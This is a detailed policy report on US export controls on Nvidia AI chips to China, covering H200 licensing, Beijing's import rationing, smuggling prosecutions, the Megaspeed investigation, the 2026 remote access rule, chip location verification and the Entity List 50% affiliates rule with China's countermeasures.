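The overall approval rate of about one in four is weak evidence of how carefully officials examined the buyers. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, took it as a sign that BIS had not approved everything indiscriminately, according to Inquisitr, but the volume cap alone would have prevented BIS from approving all the applications. Under the cap, Nvidia and AMD would have needed American sales of 6.9 million chips to send 3.4 million to China. In October 2025 Nvidia put its sales outside China of all Hopper chips, the generation that includes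 the H200, at about 4 million.

Critics accuse BIS of licensing sales to military companies, but only Tencent was clearly on the Pentagon's list of such companies when BIS approved the sale. Inquisitr cites a Bloomberg Law report that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list after BIS had cleared their licences. This fits Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, since the BIS summary dates from May and the Pentagon completed its 2026 review in June.

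However, BIS had good reason to expect the three additions. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the Pentagon had told Congress that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD belonged on the list. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new version that included them and withdrew it the same day. Tencent and Alibaba deny being military companies.

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House committee, called Maginfra and New Matrix, two of the intermediaries in Nvidia's applications, suspected "smuggling fronts". Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to the blacklisted investment company Wise Road, to assemble H200 servers. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low. That is hard to understand given New Matrix's empty office,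 although an empty office does not prove smuggling.

### From licence to delivery

In the May records, BIS marked the approved licences "approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress on 14 July that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, and several large internet companies had each received about the same number by November, according to a Reuters story carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

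On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. Kress had replaced Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the licences and resigned the week before. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data centre sales out of its next forecast, as Betz (2026) noted in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

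The number of chips behind the $2.4 billion depends on the price. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per H200. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. If "several" companies means five, their reported deliveries come to 50,000 chips, worth $1.35 billion at the same price. The only sale price published since then comes from EconoTimes, which found a university purchase in October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, more than $60,000. At that price $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 40,000 chips, but a university buying two cards from a dealer pays much more per card than ByteDance does when it buys thousands.

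Sales and deliveries therefore match only if Nvidia charged nearly $50,000 per chip or sold complete systems that included other equipment. Otherwise, Nvidia sold more chips than news reports have traced to customers. Some of these chips may never have entered the mainland, because a company can record a sale when the customer takes control of the goods in Hong Kong.

There is a much larger discrepancy in the reported 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. The figure comes from a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter. If they had all come through the United States, someone would also have paid about $4 billion in duty on chips that had no permission to enter China. Kessler's July statement covered Hong Kong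 too, so nearly all of them would have had to arrive in less than four months.

The published figures cannot be reconciled. Nvidia may still own most of the stock, in which case it would not count as sales, or the two people who described it to Reuters may have overstated its size. Nvidia's revenue figure is more reliable because the company is legally responsible for its accuracy, but it does not measure how many chips Chinese companies are using.

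### Why Beijing held the chips back

Chinese policy on the H200 changed several times. In mid-January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips, but by May no buyer had received any. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was considering imports of about 200,000, less than half the number Chinese companies had requested. DeepSeek was on the shortlist of buyers.

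According to Reuters, Beijing held back mainly because it was reluctant to depend more on American technology. The history of the controls gives it good reason. The US government had stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, and Trump, who had allowed the H200 by announcement, could forbid it the same way. If he did, a data centre full of Nvidia chips would have no supply of replacements. Each H200 a company installs may also reduce demand for Huawei and Cambricon chips.

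The American conditions probably made the H200 less attractive. Chinese regulators had already alleged that Nvidia's H20 posed security risks, and every H200 shipment had to pass through a laboratory in the United States. Chinese buyers also had to give BIS information about their customers and security.

Beijing stopped short of a complete ban because its AI companies needed the chips. Huawei could not meet demand, and by late October a Chinese dealer was quoting roughly three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s, according to EconoTimes. Import approvals let officials give a few companies enough chips for their most demanding work and leave the rest of the market to domestic suppliers. Officials could also ration approvals in response to US actions.

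Beijing had less reason to object to Nvidia chips outside the mainland. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and The Information reported that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres in China. A Chinese company that trains its models abroad can use Nvidia chips without putting them in a domestic data centre that Huawei could supply. If Washington then cuts off the chips, the damage is mostly outside China.

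But the H200 licences do not allow this, because the milder review policy applies only in China. A company that wanted to move its chips from a Hong Kong warehouse to a data centre in Malaysia would need another licence, which BIS would presumptively refuse. Washington had approved the chips for use in China, where Beijing did not want many of them, but not in places where Beijing would have objected less.

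### The dispute in Washington

The administration argues that sales under strict conditions keep Chinese developers on American technology. In defense of its licensing, the Commerce Department cites the January rule, which it says adds significant security requirements. Nvidia says the reviews took more than half a year and allowed only limited volumes. After the committee released the records, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on Nvidia's sales were needed, according to *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast.

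Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that military-linked companies had received over 30% of the chips. That share is correct for approvals, since the four buyers on the Pentagon's list account for 272,000 of the 879,868 chips approved, but nobody has published a figure for deliveries. The approvals did not break the January rule as written, which excludes companies on the Entity List and those that meet the export regulations' definition of a military user. The Pentagon's list uses a broader test, under which ties to the Chinese state's programmes for combining civilian and military industry can be enough.

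That difference is a better answer to the charge of illegality than to the worry behind it, because a cloud company can rent computing to the army without being part of it. The rule forbids such rentals, but it depends on Tencent or Alibaba to identify and refuse military customers, and the Chinese government could order them not to.

Critics' other main concern is the total amount of computing power. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so the approved chips equal at least 880,000 H100s. If all of them had arrived, China would have gained as much processing power as Epoch AI estimates Huawei, its leading chipmaker, will produce in 2026, and with faster memory. The critics are right that BIS approved a very large transfer, but the actual transfer was much smaller. Even 89,000 chips would equal only about a tenth of Huawei's output. Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error"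 relative to the market.

Beijing, not BIS, kept the number that low, which weakens the administration's case. The administration cannot credit its safeguards with limiting the risk, because they had allowed nearly ten times as many chips. The sales have also done little to keep Chinese developers on American technology, since most of those developers never received the chips.

BIS's handling of the applications has also drawn criticism. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November that Kessler had pressed his staff over the preceding months to speed up approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. According to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. BIS said that several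 agencies consult on its decisions. Both accounts can be true, because an agency can be consulted and then overruled. If the pressure continued after May, total approvals may by now be well above 879,868.

The administration was divided. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 11 November, that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled them. Their account relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with an unusual statement from BIS a few days later that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the bureau's new rule on rented computing.

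### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress has tried to take part of the decision away from the Commerce Department. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump's announcement, and his committee approved it in January by 42 votes to 2. As introduced, the bill would let Congress review sales of advanced AI chips somewhat as it reviews arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing a sale to China or another adversary, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution.

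The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale. Congress has never stopped an arms sale under the procedure on which the bill is modelled. The requirement to notify Congress would probably have more effect, because lawmakers would learn about a licence for Tencent or New Matrix while they could still object, instead of six months later.

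Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That month Beijing denounced the act and two other chip measures in the bill as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

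The text that House and Senate negotiators released on 8 December still contains the act, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines and the Chip Security Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) cites a report that the text also bans sales of Blackwell chips to China, which would turn the current licensing policy on those chips into law. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days.

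## Megaspeed, smuggling and rented computing abroad

Since October 2022, Chinese companies have used Nvidia's best chips not only through licensed sales but also by paying smugglers to bring restricted chips into China, buying them through subsidiaries in other countries, and renting them in data centres that others own. Only the smuggling was illegal from the start, though news reports often call all three evasion.

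| Route | Position under US rules |
|---|---|
| Smuggling restricted chips into China | Illegal since the licence requirements of 2022 |
| Purchase by a Chinese company's foreign unit, for use outside China | Generally allowed until 17 November 2023, then only with a licence |
| Renting from a foreign data centre with no Chinese owner | Generally allowed until 19 November 2026, then only with a licence above a set volume |

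The second date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule, which extended the licence requirement to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they operate.

The routes can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a Singaporean company buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia. If a Chinese customer rents them there, nobody has broken the rules that applied until November 2026. If the chips go on to Shenzhen, that is smuggling. If the Singaporean company secretly has a Chinese parent company, the original sale already needed a licence. All of these questions have come up about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

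### The smuggling cases

Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, the Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November.

In Texas, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors said they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about seven months. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

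In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending about 400 A100s to China through Malaysia. The defendants allegedly used a Tampa company that presented itself as a property business.

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York brought the largest case, charging three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to supply China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

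Prosecutors say the defendants in these cases lied about who would use the goods and usually shipped them through a third country. Singapore has prosecuted similar conduct as fraud, charging three men in February 2025 with deceiving server suppliers about the final user. It could not charge them with breaking American export law because it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", a position quoted in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

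### How many chips reached China

Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found, so any total is an estimate. The best-known estimate comes from a June 2025 report for the think tank CNAS by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because they started from press reports of smuggling and made assumptions about how much those reports had missed.

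In July 2025, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. It reported a price of about $489,000 for a server with eight B200s, or roughly $61,000 per chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, or 65,000 a year at the same pace. That is about half the CNAS median, but the newspaper counted only sales it had evidence for.

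The New York indictment makes the bottom of the CNAS range look too low. If a chip and its share of the server cost $35,000, the $510 million shipment alone contained almost 15,000 chips. But the shipment took place in 2025, and the charges are unproven.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The guilty plea in Texas has since shown that to be wrong. Nvidia has also argued that large data centres built from smuggled parts make little sense, because they get no official support or repairs. That would probably make smuggled systems less reliable, but buyers who paid $61,000 per chip evidently thought they were worth it. If the CNAS median is about right, smugglers brought more chips into China in 2024 than the roughly 89,000 H200s implied by Nvidia's reported licensed sales in the autumn of 2026.

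### What Megaspeed bought, and for whom

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and took its current name in March 2023. Bloomberg estimated from Malaysian and Indonesian trade records that Megaspeed had acquired about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). At around $40,000 per chip, including servers and networking, that would be about 115,000 chips.

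Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to filings reported by AsiaOne, while it spent less than $1 million in cash on investments. Its revenue that year was $294 million. Customers or suppliers must therefore have financed most of the expansion.

One of those customers was Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, signed a services agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. Records show a prepayment of up to about $474 million that June. A source close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement was for renting AI computing. A Reuters source said Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies in Southeast Asia, and had received assets as collateral. Radar Digital warns against adding this sum to the $4.6 billion, because the $4.6 billion is for hardware purchases and Apex's payments were advances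 for services.

A customer that pays so much in advance and holds a claim on the supplier's assets bears much of an owner's risk, but legally Alibaba was renting. The arrangement was probably lawful as long as Megaspeed owned and ran the chips outside China and had no Chinese parent. If Megaspeed defaulted and Apex took over the chips, that transfer would need a licence.

Much therefore depends on who owns Megaspeed. On paper, its parent is Swiftdata, a Singaporean company founded in October 2023, and both companies list the same two Singapore citizens as their only officers. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the US government has been investigating the ownership and possible smuggling. No agency has published evidence that Megaspeed has a hidden Chinese owner or that any of its chips went to China.

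### The investigation

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal part of the inquiry.

Several newspapers reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025, as 吳 (2026) recounts in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*. The Commerce and Justice Departments issued their joint statement to rebut such reports, and presented the handover as a normal step. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says that the Commerce Department did pause its work, but at the Justice Department's request.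 Prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back from a criminal case, so a pause is not in itself a sign of interference. As of 11 November 2026, nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

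Hours later BIS put Megaspeed, Apex, Swiftdata and four related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for license applications. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place.

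Chris McGuire, the former official who had criticised the H200 licences, questioned whether the listing could stop sales of AI chips at all. BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends such listings to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS replied that it did not need the footnote because its rules already cover AI chips made anywhere. BIS seems to be right about AI chips, since the foreign direct product rule for them applies worldwide. The omission could matter for foreign-made equipment that is not itself controlled.

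The listing also came late. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, and a listed company can keep using the chips it has. The listing will mostly affect purchases from other suppliers, replacement parts and, above all, Alibaba's Apex.

Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous, said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips and promised to fight the listing by every legal means. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Publishing the chips' serial numbers and locations could settle whether any are missing, but would not settle who owns Megaspeed.

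Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since October 2025 over suspected breaches of Singaporean law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November 2026 that the investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

### Why renting was lawful

When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, it sends data and receives results, but the chip stays in Malaysia. Under the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014, this did not count as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence.

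BIS wrote its first opinion on rented computing long before anyone trained large language models. Renting computers seemed a poor substitute for owning them then, but it is often a good one for AI developers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to bring remote access under export control law, but the bill did not become law.

In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier could need a licence if it knew a cloud company would use its chips to train models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial customers could still rent computing power.

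*The Wall Street Journal* described one such deal in November 2025. An Indonesian telecommunications company had bought 32 Nvidia NVL72 systems, containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, for a data centre whose customer was to be INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. Under the rules of the time, INF Tech could use the chips remotely from Shanghai without a licence, although BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence to ship them there.

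### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The Biden administration tried to limit the number of chips available abroad instead of banning rentals. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners faced few limits. China and other countries under an arms embargo remained largely cut off. Most others, including Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, received a quota.

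The basic quota was 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government could double it by giving the United States certain assurances. Data centre companies could apply for a special status that let them buy more if they took security measures and checked their customers. Small orders did not count towards the quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also put the weights of the most advanced closed AI models under export control for the first time.

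Megaspeed's estimated 115,000 chips would have exceeded the combined basic quotas of two countries. A company like it would have needed the special status, and BIS would have reviewed its owners and customers before the chips shipped.

The chip industry objected strongly to the quotas. SIA (2025), the American industry's trade association, called them poorly calibrated in its April 2025 comments and complained that they covered mainstream products regardless of use or cluster size. Countries with quotas resented being treated as risks. The new administration gave the most weight to the objection that buyers who could not get American chips might turn to Chinese ones.

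Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months, during which a company in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent could still buy any number of Nvidia chips without a US licence. Malaysia partly filled the gap in July 2025 by requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips.

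After the announcement, lawyers disagreed about which rules still applied to Chinese companies' foreign units. The Diffusion Rule had replaced the older text that required a licence for these units, and BIS was not enforcing the new text. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that the units needed a licence.

Megaspeed had built up its assets in 2024, and Nvidia stopped supplying it within weeks of when the quotas would have taken effect, so the decision not to enforce them did not create the company. At most, the decision made it easier for others to do what Megaspeed had done.

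### The remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to certain companies. BIS reviews applications case by case.

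The limit is 12 million TPP. An H200 has a TPP of 15,830, so

12,000,000 / 15,830 ≈ 758 chips.

The limit is about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at about 36,000 TPP each. An NVL72 system has a TPP of about 2.9 million, so four systems are just below the limit and five exceed it. The Indonesian data centre that INF Tech was to use, with 32 systems, would have almost eight times the limit.

A company could still do useful work below the limit. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 758 H200s would take about eight months to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 18 days for 10,000 H200s. Eight months is too slow to compete at the frontier, but the 758 chips could adapt an existing model or run one for many customers.

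A customer could try to rent 700 chips in each of several places. To prevent this, the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Unconnected sites count separately, but they are of little use for training a single model.

The rule applies to customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by registering a subsidiary in Singapore. Moving its headquarters there might work, and some Chinese firms have done so to reduce their exposure to US-China tensions. BIS expects data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

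The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence even if it bought the chips for another purpose. One that was doing so before 19 November must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

A second requirement covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Suppliers need a licence to send AI chips there to any customer, whether a Malaysian bank or a company like Megaspeed, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent and the supplier files reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

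### Contracts and objections

Many cloud contracts now have a deadline. An operator with a large Chinese customer must obtain a licence by 17 February, reduce the service below the limit or risk its future supply of chips. Obtaining a licence in time may be difficult, since Nvidia says the H200 reviews took more than half a year. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Huawei began renting out its own chips abroad less than two weeks after the rule took effect, giving Chinese customers a weaker alternative.

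An exemption for "commercial recommender systems" will soften the rule's effect. These systems, which are central to ByteDance's business, choose which videos or products to show each user, and BIS says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption looks like the easiest part of the rule to abuse, because the same chips can recommend videos in the evening and train a language model at night, and normally only the operator or the customer would know.

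Lawyers have focused on the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". A company accused of breaking the law in 2024 would cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and it would have a strong case if it had only rented out computing.

A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations commented on how the rule came about, saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres.

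There is also a serious argument for leaving rentals unrestricted. A chip in Malaysia earns money for a non-Chinese company, and the United States can cut off its maintenance or press the operator to drop a customer more easily than if the chip were in China. However, a customer keeps any model it trained on rented chips, even after the rental ends or its access is cut off.

American policy is inconsistent on this point. Chinese companies can get a case-by-case review for H200s in China, and now for rented computing abroad, but not for H200s they want to own in Malaysia. The arrangement in China gives the United States the least control over the chips.

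### Chips that report their location

Inspectors cannot visit every data centre, so members of Congress want exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The Chip Security Act, as introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would require this within 180 days of becoming law. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The defence bill that negotiators released on 8 December 2026 contains a version of the act.

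GPS works badly inside buildings and is easy to fake, so most proposals rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone copies the chip's key, because another computer could then answer from the right place.

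Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. Nvidia opposes mandatory controls that would let someone disable a chip remotely, because hackers could exploit them. A location check does not require the ability to disable a chip, but Chinese regulators have already treated the proposals as a security risk. Mandatory checks could make licensed chips harder to sell in China.

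Location checks would help most against smuggling. BIS would learn within days that a batch of chips had moved or stopped responding, instead of finding an empty warehouse a year later. The checks would not detect rentals, because a chip in Malaysia reports the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

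## Subsidiaries of listed firms, the 50% rule and China's countermeasures

When BIS put Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore unit on the Entity List in November 2026, it had to name seven companies individually. Large Chinese companies can have hundreds of subsidiaries, and BIS has to find each one before it can list it. In September 2025, BIS tried to cover them all with a single ownership test. China announced broad export controls ten days later, and by mid-November that year both governments had suspended their measures.

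### Inspur's two free years

Until September 2025, a listing covered the named company and any part of it that was not a separate legal entity, such as a branch office. In an example from the law firm Davis Polk, listing a Chinese company did not cover its Malaysian subsidiary, because the subsidiary was a separate legal entity.

Inspur, China's largest server maker, benefited from this for two years. On 2 March 2023 BIS listed the parent company, Inspur Group, for acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation, but it did not list Inspur Electronic Information, the subsidiary that builds the servers. The subsidiary could still buy Intel and AMD processors, memory and network chips without a licence. It could also buy Nvidia's reduced-performance AI chips (the A800 and H800 until October 2023, then the H20) on the same terms as any unlisted Chinese company. Suppliers broke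 the law only if they knew the goods were for the parent or for a prohibited use, such as a supercomputer.

Inspur Electronic Information's revenue rose by 74% in 2024, to about 115 billion yuan, as Chinese internet companies built AI data centres. On 25 March 2025 BIS added it and five other Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List, citing Inspur's work on supercomputers for military use. Its revenue still grew by about 90% in the first half of 2025, although many of the servers it sold may have contained parts bought before the listing.

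Even then, the controls did not cover Aivres, a server company partly owned by Inspur, because it is based in California and a sale from one Californian company to another is not an export. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Aivres supplied the Nvidia systems for the Indonesian data centre that INF Tech was going to use.

A listed company can also create new subsidiaries. Kharon, which researches company ownership for exporters and banks, describes Chinese technology companies that did so within weeks of being listed. When BIS listed Shanghai Suochen, which makes engineering software, it included one direct subsidiary. Kharon then found several more subsidiaries one level further down the ownership chain that had done business with military customers for years.

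### How the 50% rule counts ownership

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the 50% rule or affiliates rule. It automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. The rule took effect immediately, with some exceptions for up to 60 days (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

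BIS adds up the stakes of all listed owners and counts indirect ownership. Suppose Alpha and Beta are on the Entity List and the other four companies in the table are not.

| Company | Owners | Restricted under the 50% rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Alpha 60%, unlisted investors 40% | Yes |
| Delta | Gamma 50%, unlisted investors 50% | Yes |
| Epsilon | Alpha 30%, Beta 20%, unlisted investors 50% | Yes, since 30% + 20% = 50% |
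| Zeta | Alpha 32%, unlisted investors 68% | No |

Gamma's entire 50% stake in Delta counts toward the 50% threshold because Gamma is itself restricted, even though Alpha's economic share in Delta is only 60% × 50% = 30%.

Zeta is in roughly the same position as Inspur Electronic Information. Inspur Group controlled that company as its largest shareholder but held only about 32% of the shares, so the 50% rule alone would not have covered it in 2023. BIS called minority stakes a red flag, which means exporters must look more closely but do not automatically need a licence. A test based on control would have covered Inspur's server business but would be harder for exporters to apply.

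The rule also moved much of the work from BIS to exporters. Besides searching the list for a customer's name, a supplier had to trace the customer's owners and their owners in turn. A supplier that knew a customer had a listed owner but could not establish the size of the stake had to apply for a licence or give up the sale.

### How many companies it reached

WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies, identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the rule restricted, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the list itself. Kharon had estimated before the rule came out that it would affect thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Both firms sell the screening that the rule made necessary, so they had a commercial interest in high numbers, but an average of 15 subsidiaries per listed company is plausible. The Wire China, a news magazine in the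 same group as WireScreen, counted more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries for Huawei and SMIC combined.

The number of companies is a poor guide to the amount of trade, because many subsidiaries buy nothing from the United States and BIS had already listed more than 150 Huawei affiliates by name. The rule mattered more for companies whose subsidiaries BIS had never listed. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, said the rule might affect factories that make older chips and makers of aircraft and medical equipment, among others.

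According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), the rule did not cover affiliates of companies that were only on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list. Tencent was on that list but not on the Entity List, so its subsidiaries could buy as before.

### China's controls of October 2025

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced its broadest export controls yet on rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and coatings. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The ministry added five elements to the seven it had controlled since April. For the first time it also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as the United States had long done for chips made with American technology.

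Some foreign goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% of their value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. The ministry planned to review exports case by case if they were for making processors at 14 nanometres and below or memory with at least 256 layers. It also adopted its own 50% rule, under which it would generally refuse exports to companies on China's control lists and to subsidiaries at least half owned by them.

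Chinese officials named the American 50% rule among their reasons for the Chinese controls. The controls were probably too detailed to have been drafted in the ten days after the rule was issued, so the rule may explain their timing better than their content. On 10 October President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and new controls on critical software, both from 1 November.

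### Nexperia and the car makers

The 50% rule had its most visible consequences in the Netherlands. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which cost a few cents each. Cars contain hundreds of them. The Chinese company Wingtech, which BIS had listed in December 2024, owned all of Nexperia. The rule would therefore bar Nexperia from buying American goods without a licence after a 60-day grace period.

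On 30 September 2025, a day after the rule came out, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to give himself a veto over Nexperia's main decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The Dutch government said it acted because Zhang was mismanaging the company and might move its technology and production to China. But court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to qualify for an exemption from the planned rule. Both governments had a reason to want Zhang out, and the timing alone does not prove that the US government ordered his removal.

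On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting their products. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sent about 70% of its chips to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging. Car makers could not easily switch suppliers, because they have to test even a simple replacement part before using it in a brake or airbag system. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, losing about 110,000 cars. It put the cost at 150 billion yen, roughly $1 billion. Bosch, a large German parts maker, cut working hours at some of its factories.

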